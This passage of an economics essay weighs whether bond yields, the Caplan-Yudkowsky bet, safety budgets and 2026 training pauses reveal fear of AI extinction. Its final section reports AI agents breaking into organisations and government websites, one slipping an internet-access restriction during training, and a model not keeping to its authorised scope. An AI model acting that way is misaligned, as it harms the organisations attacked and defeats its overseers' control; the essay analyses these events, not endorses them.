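Research on nuclear war is closer to the case of AI. Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod found a link between saving and the perceived chance of war in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans. Their paper's title, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, suggests that people who saw a higher risk saved less. Chow and colleagues describe the study as finding that these people saved *more*, which would contradict their own theory, but this looks like a slip. Slemrod also found that people saved less in countries where the public saw a greater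 risk, but he compared only 19 countries, which differed in many other ways.

Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields on American government bonds changed around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released new AI models. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at its current price. Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors more worried about extinction or more hopeful about growth. Instead, they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected human-level AI sooner.

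In the paper's simplest model, the average AI release made investors lower their annual probability of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points, or lower their growth forecast by about half as much. It is odd that better AI would make people less worried about AI. Some of the movement in bond prices must have another cause, because the prices of inflation-linked and ordinary bonds changed relative to each other, which a change in extinction risk alone would not produce.

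Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates that on this reading, the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered investors' estimate of the annual probability of doom or bliss by three percentage points. Their estimate would have to have started at 3% a year or more, which is at least a 26% chance over ten years. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought doom or bliss was that likely in early 2023.

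Björkegren also added open models, which anyone can download and modify, to the analysis. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models but rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones, so the overall change was roughly zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors were probably reacting to something other than how dangerous AI is, such as who will profit from AI. Release dates may also have coincided with other financial news. With a few dozen releases in three years, chance could still explain a good deal of the pattern.

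Other economists doubt that AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which AI speeds up annual growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on the safest investments falls to near zero. If the gains go mainly to people who own shares, everyone else may expect to be poorer and therefore save more. An earlier piece on the same website, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mostly brings new products, for instance, people might value extra money as much as before and have no reason to spend more today. Chow and colleagues accept that exception, but point out that a risk of extinction would still raise interest rates.

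### Who sets the price

Even if the theory is right, the buyers whose trades move long-term interest rates may not be thinking about extinction. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to match the payments they have promised, and central banks buy them to influence the economy. In simple models, the interest rate reflects an average of everyone's beliefs, with richer investors counting for more. If investors with 5% of the money put the risk of extinction at 20% over ten years and the rest put it at zero, the rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points higher.

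In most markets, a few well-informed traders can correct a wrong price because they profit from doing so. A trader who thought investors were ignoring the risk of extinction could bet that bond prices would fall. But he would benefit only if other investors became frightened while he could still spend his winnings. If they noticed nothing until extinction, he would lose money every year until then.

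People who do believe in the danger may not change their saving much. Suppose someone divides her money between this decade and the next, earns no interest and has the logarithmic utility from the shelter calculation. If she is sure to survive, she spends half now. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will die before the second decade, she spends 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%. An economist looking at her bank account would probably mistake the extra spending for an ordinary purchase, such as a car.

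Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a whole do not expect extinction within a few years. The few thousand people who build and fund AI hold a small part of the world's savings, so interest rates are poor evidence of what they believe.

### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

When two people who disagree about whether the world will end agree on a loan, we can interpret its terms without knowing who sets the market interest rate. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a loan of this kind, as a bet, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky could not collect winnings after the end of the world, so Caplan paid him $100 at the start. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

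If nobody dies, Yudkowsky has simply borrowed $100 for 13 years at a real interest rate of about 5.5%, since 1.055¹³ is about 2. Let *i* be the real interest rate at which he could otherwise have borrowed, and *p* his probability that AI ends the world before the deadline. Borrowing $100 elsewhere would leave him owing $100 × (1 + *i*)¹³. Leaving aside that he wouldn't have to repay that loan after extinction either, he could instead treat *i* as the return he can earn on the $100 and compare what it would be worth by the deadline with what he expects to pay Caplan. The bet is then worth taking if

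100 × (1 + *i*)¹³ > (1 − *p*) × 200

so *p* must be greater than 1 − (1 + *i*)¹³/2.

| Real annual return on the $100 | Lowest *p* at which the bet pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% or more | 0% |

Two-to-one odds mean a 50% chance only if money earns nothing for 13 years, a condition journalists sometimes overlook. Someone paying off a credit card at a real interest rate of 10% should take Caplan's $100 even if he thought AI was harmless, because it would save him more than he would have to repay.

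Doubts about repayment also affect the calculation. If Yudkowsky thought there was a 10% chance that he would never have to pay even if the world survived, perhaps because one of the two men had died, the minimum probability of extinction implied by his side of the bet would fall from 35% to 28% at a 2% return. At the same return, Caplan needed to be at least 65% sure of getting his money back, so he can't have thought that extinction by 2030 was more than 35% likely.

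With only $100 at stake, other motives can easily matter more than the odds. Publicity for his cause may have been worth more to Yudkowsky than the money. If it was worth another $50 to him at the start, the minimum probability of extinction that would justify the bet, assuming a 2% return, falls to 3%. He also joked that he wanted to take advantage of Caplan's habit of winning bets. The bet fits what Yudkowsky has said for years, but his books and essays are much better evidence of what he believes.

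A larger bet would be more convincing but harder to arrange. A lender would hesitate to give $10 million to someone who plans to spend it before the world ends. If the borrower offered his house as security, the lender would be safer, but the borrower would have less to gain, since he could sell the house and spend that money instead.

Long-term contracts also don't necessarily show that a company expects humanity to survive, because the company would not have to make the remaining payments if everyone died. Anthropic, for example, has committed to paying about $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing power, under contracts, some of which run until 2045.

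### Spending on safety

Anthropic has reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026 went to safety. That small share does not necessarily conflict with its chief executive's talk of a 25% chance of disaster, because the right amount depends on how much good more computing power would do. A company that thought extinction very likely might still give safety little computing power if its safety researchers lacked ideas or staff and already had all the chips they could use.

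The 6% could also be a large sum of money. Anthropic owes about $70 billion for computing and infrastructure over the next twelve months. If a third of that were for research, 6% of the research portion would be about $1.4 billion, several times the reported price of Zuckerberg's Hawaiian estate. However, the 6% figure covers a single week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic itself decided which work to count as safety.

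A safety budget also serves other purposes. Customers want a model that follows instructions, and much of the research on keeping powerful AI under control helps with that. According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, the company also told investors that employees who joined for its safety mission could lose trust in its leaders if they thought it was falling short. Even if its directors had stopped worrying, the company could lose some of its best engineers by cutting the budget.

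Companies are probably more likely to make promises for the sake of their reputation than to spend money for it, so their spending is better evidence of how much they fear AI. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. The following year it disbanded the team responsible, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune magazine that the team had never received that much.

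Fear of losing control of AI is a good explanation of why Anthropic started safety research, since its founders cared about the subject before they had customers or regulators to please. The 6% is very weak evidence of how high they think the risk is today.

### The pauses of 2026

Several AI companies also gave up time or revenue for safety in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

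Liability and security best explain these August pauses. Both companies acted after their models had attacked real organisations, which could sue, and both restricted the kind of work that had led to the attacks. An executive who mainly feared extinction had the same reasons to worry in June. A company with no such fear would also have stopped to repair its security, though an executive who did fear extinction might well have seen the break-ins as a small example of the danger.

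OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot for help, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time the company stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the decision to a different problem, agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

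Fear of losing control is a more plausible motive here, because asking a chatbot for help harmed nobody and OpenAI's response went far beyond the one training run. But Congress was already discussing new rules for AI, and another attack, especially one on the government, would strongly encourage lawmakers to pass them. I think fear of regulation and fear of losing control explain this pause about equally well.

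Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Liability and reputation are enough to explain the decision, since such a model might go through a supplier's files when a business had asked it to tidy only its own. Cancelling a release also does little to prevent extinction if the danger is an AI system that escapes human control. Such a system could escape from the laboratory that built it, so a halt to training is better evidence that a company fears extinction.

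Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is the best candidate for a company decision that reveals belief in extinction risk. It came within two weeks after the company's stock market listing, when new shareholders would presumably have preferred speed, and it affected training itself. However, Hindustan Times reported that Amodei had promised on the day of the listing not to bend to business pressure, and a delay so soon afterwards made that promise more believable to staff, customers and regulators.

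The delay could also have made financial sense to directors who gave no thought to extinction. A delay that cost shareholders 1% of the company's $1.75 trillion value, or $17.5 billion, would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a company-destroying accident by one percentage point.

Six weeks is also short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in the essay Moran quotes. If Anthropic stopped for a full year while its rivals carried on, liability and reputation would no longer be good explanations for stopping. But an executive who put the risk of extinction at 30% might still refuse to stop if he expected the other companies to build the same thing without him.
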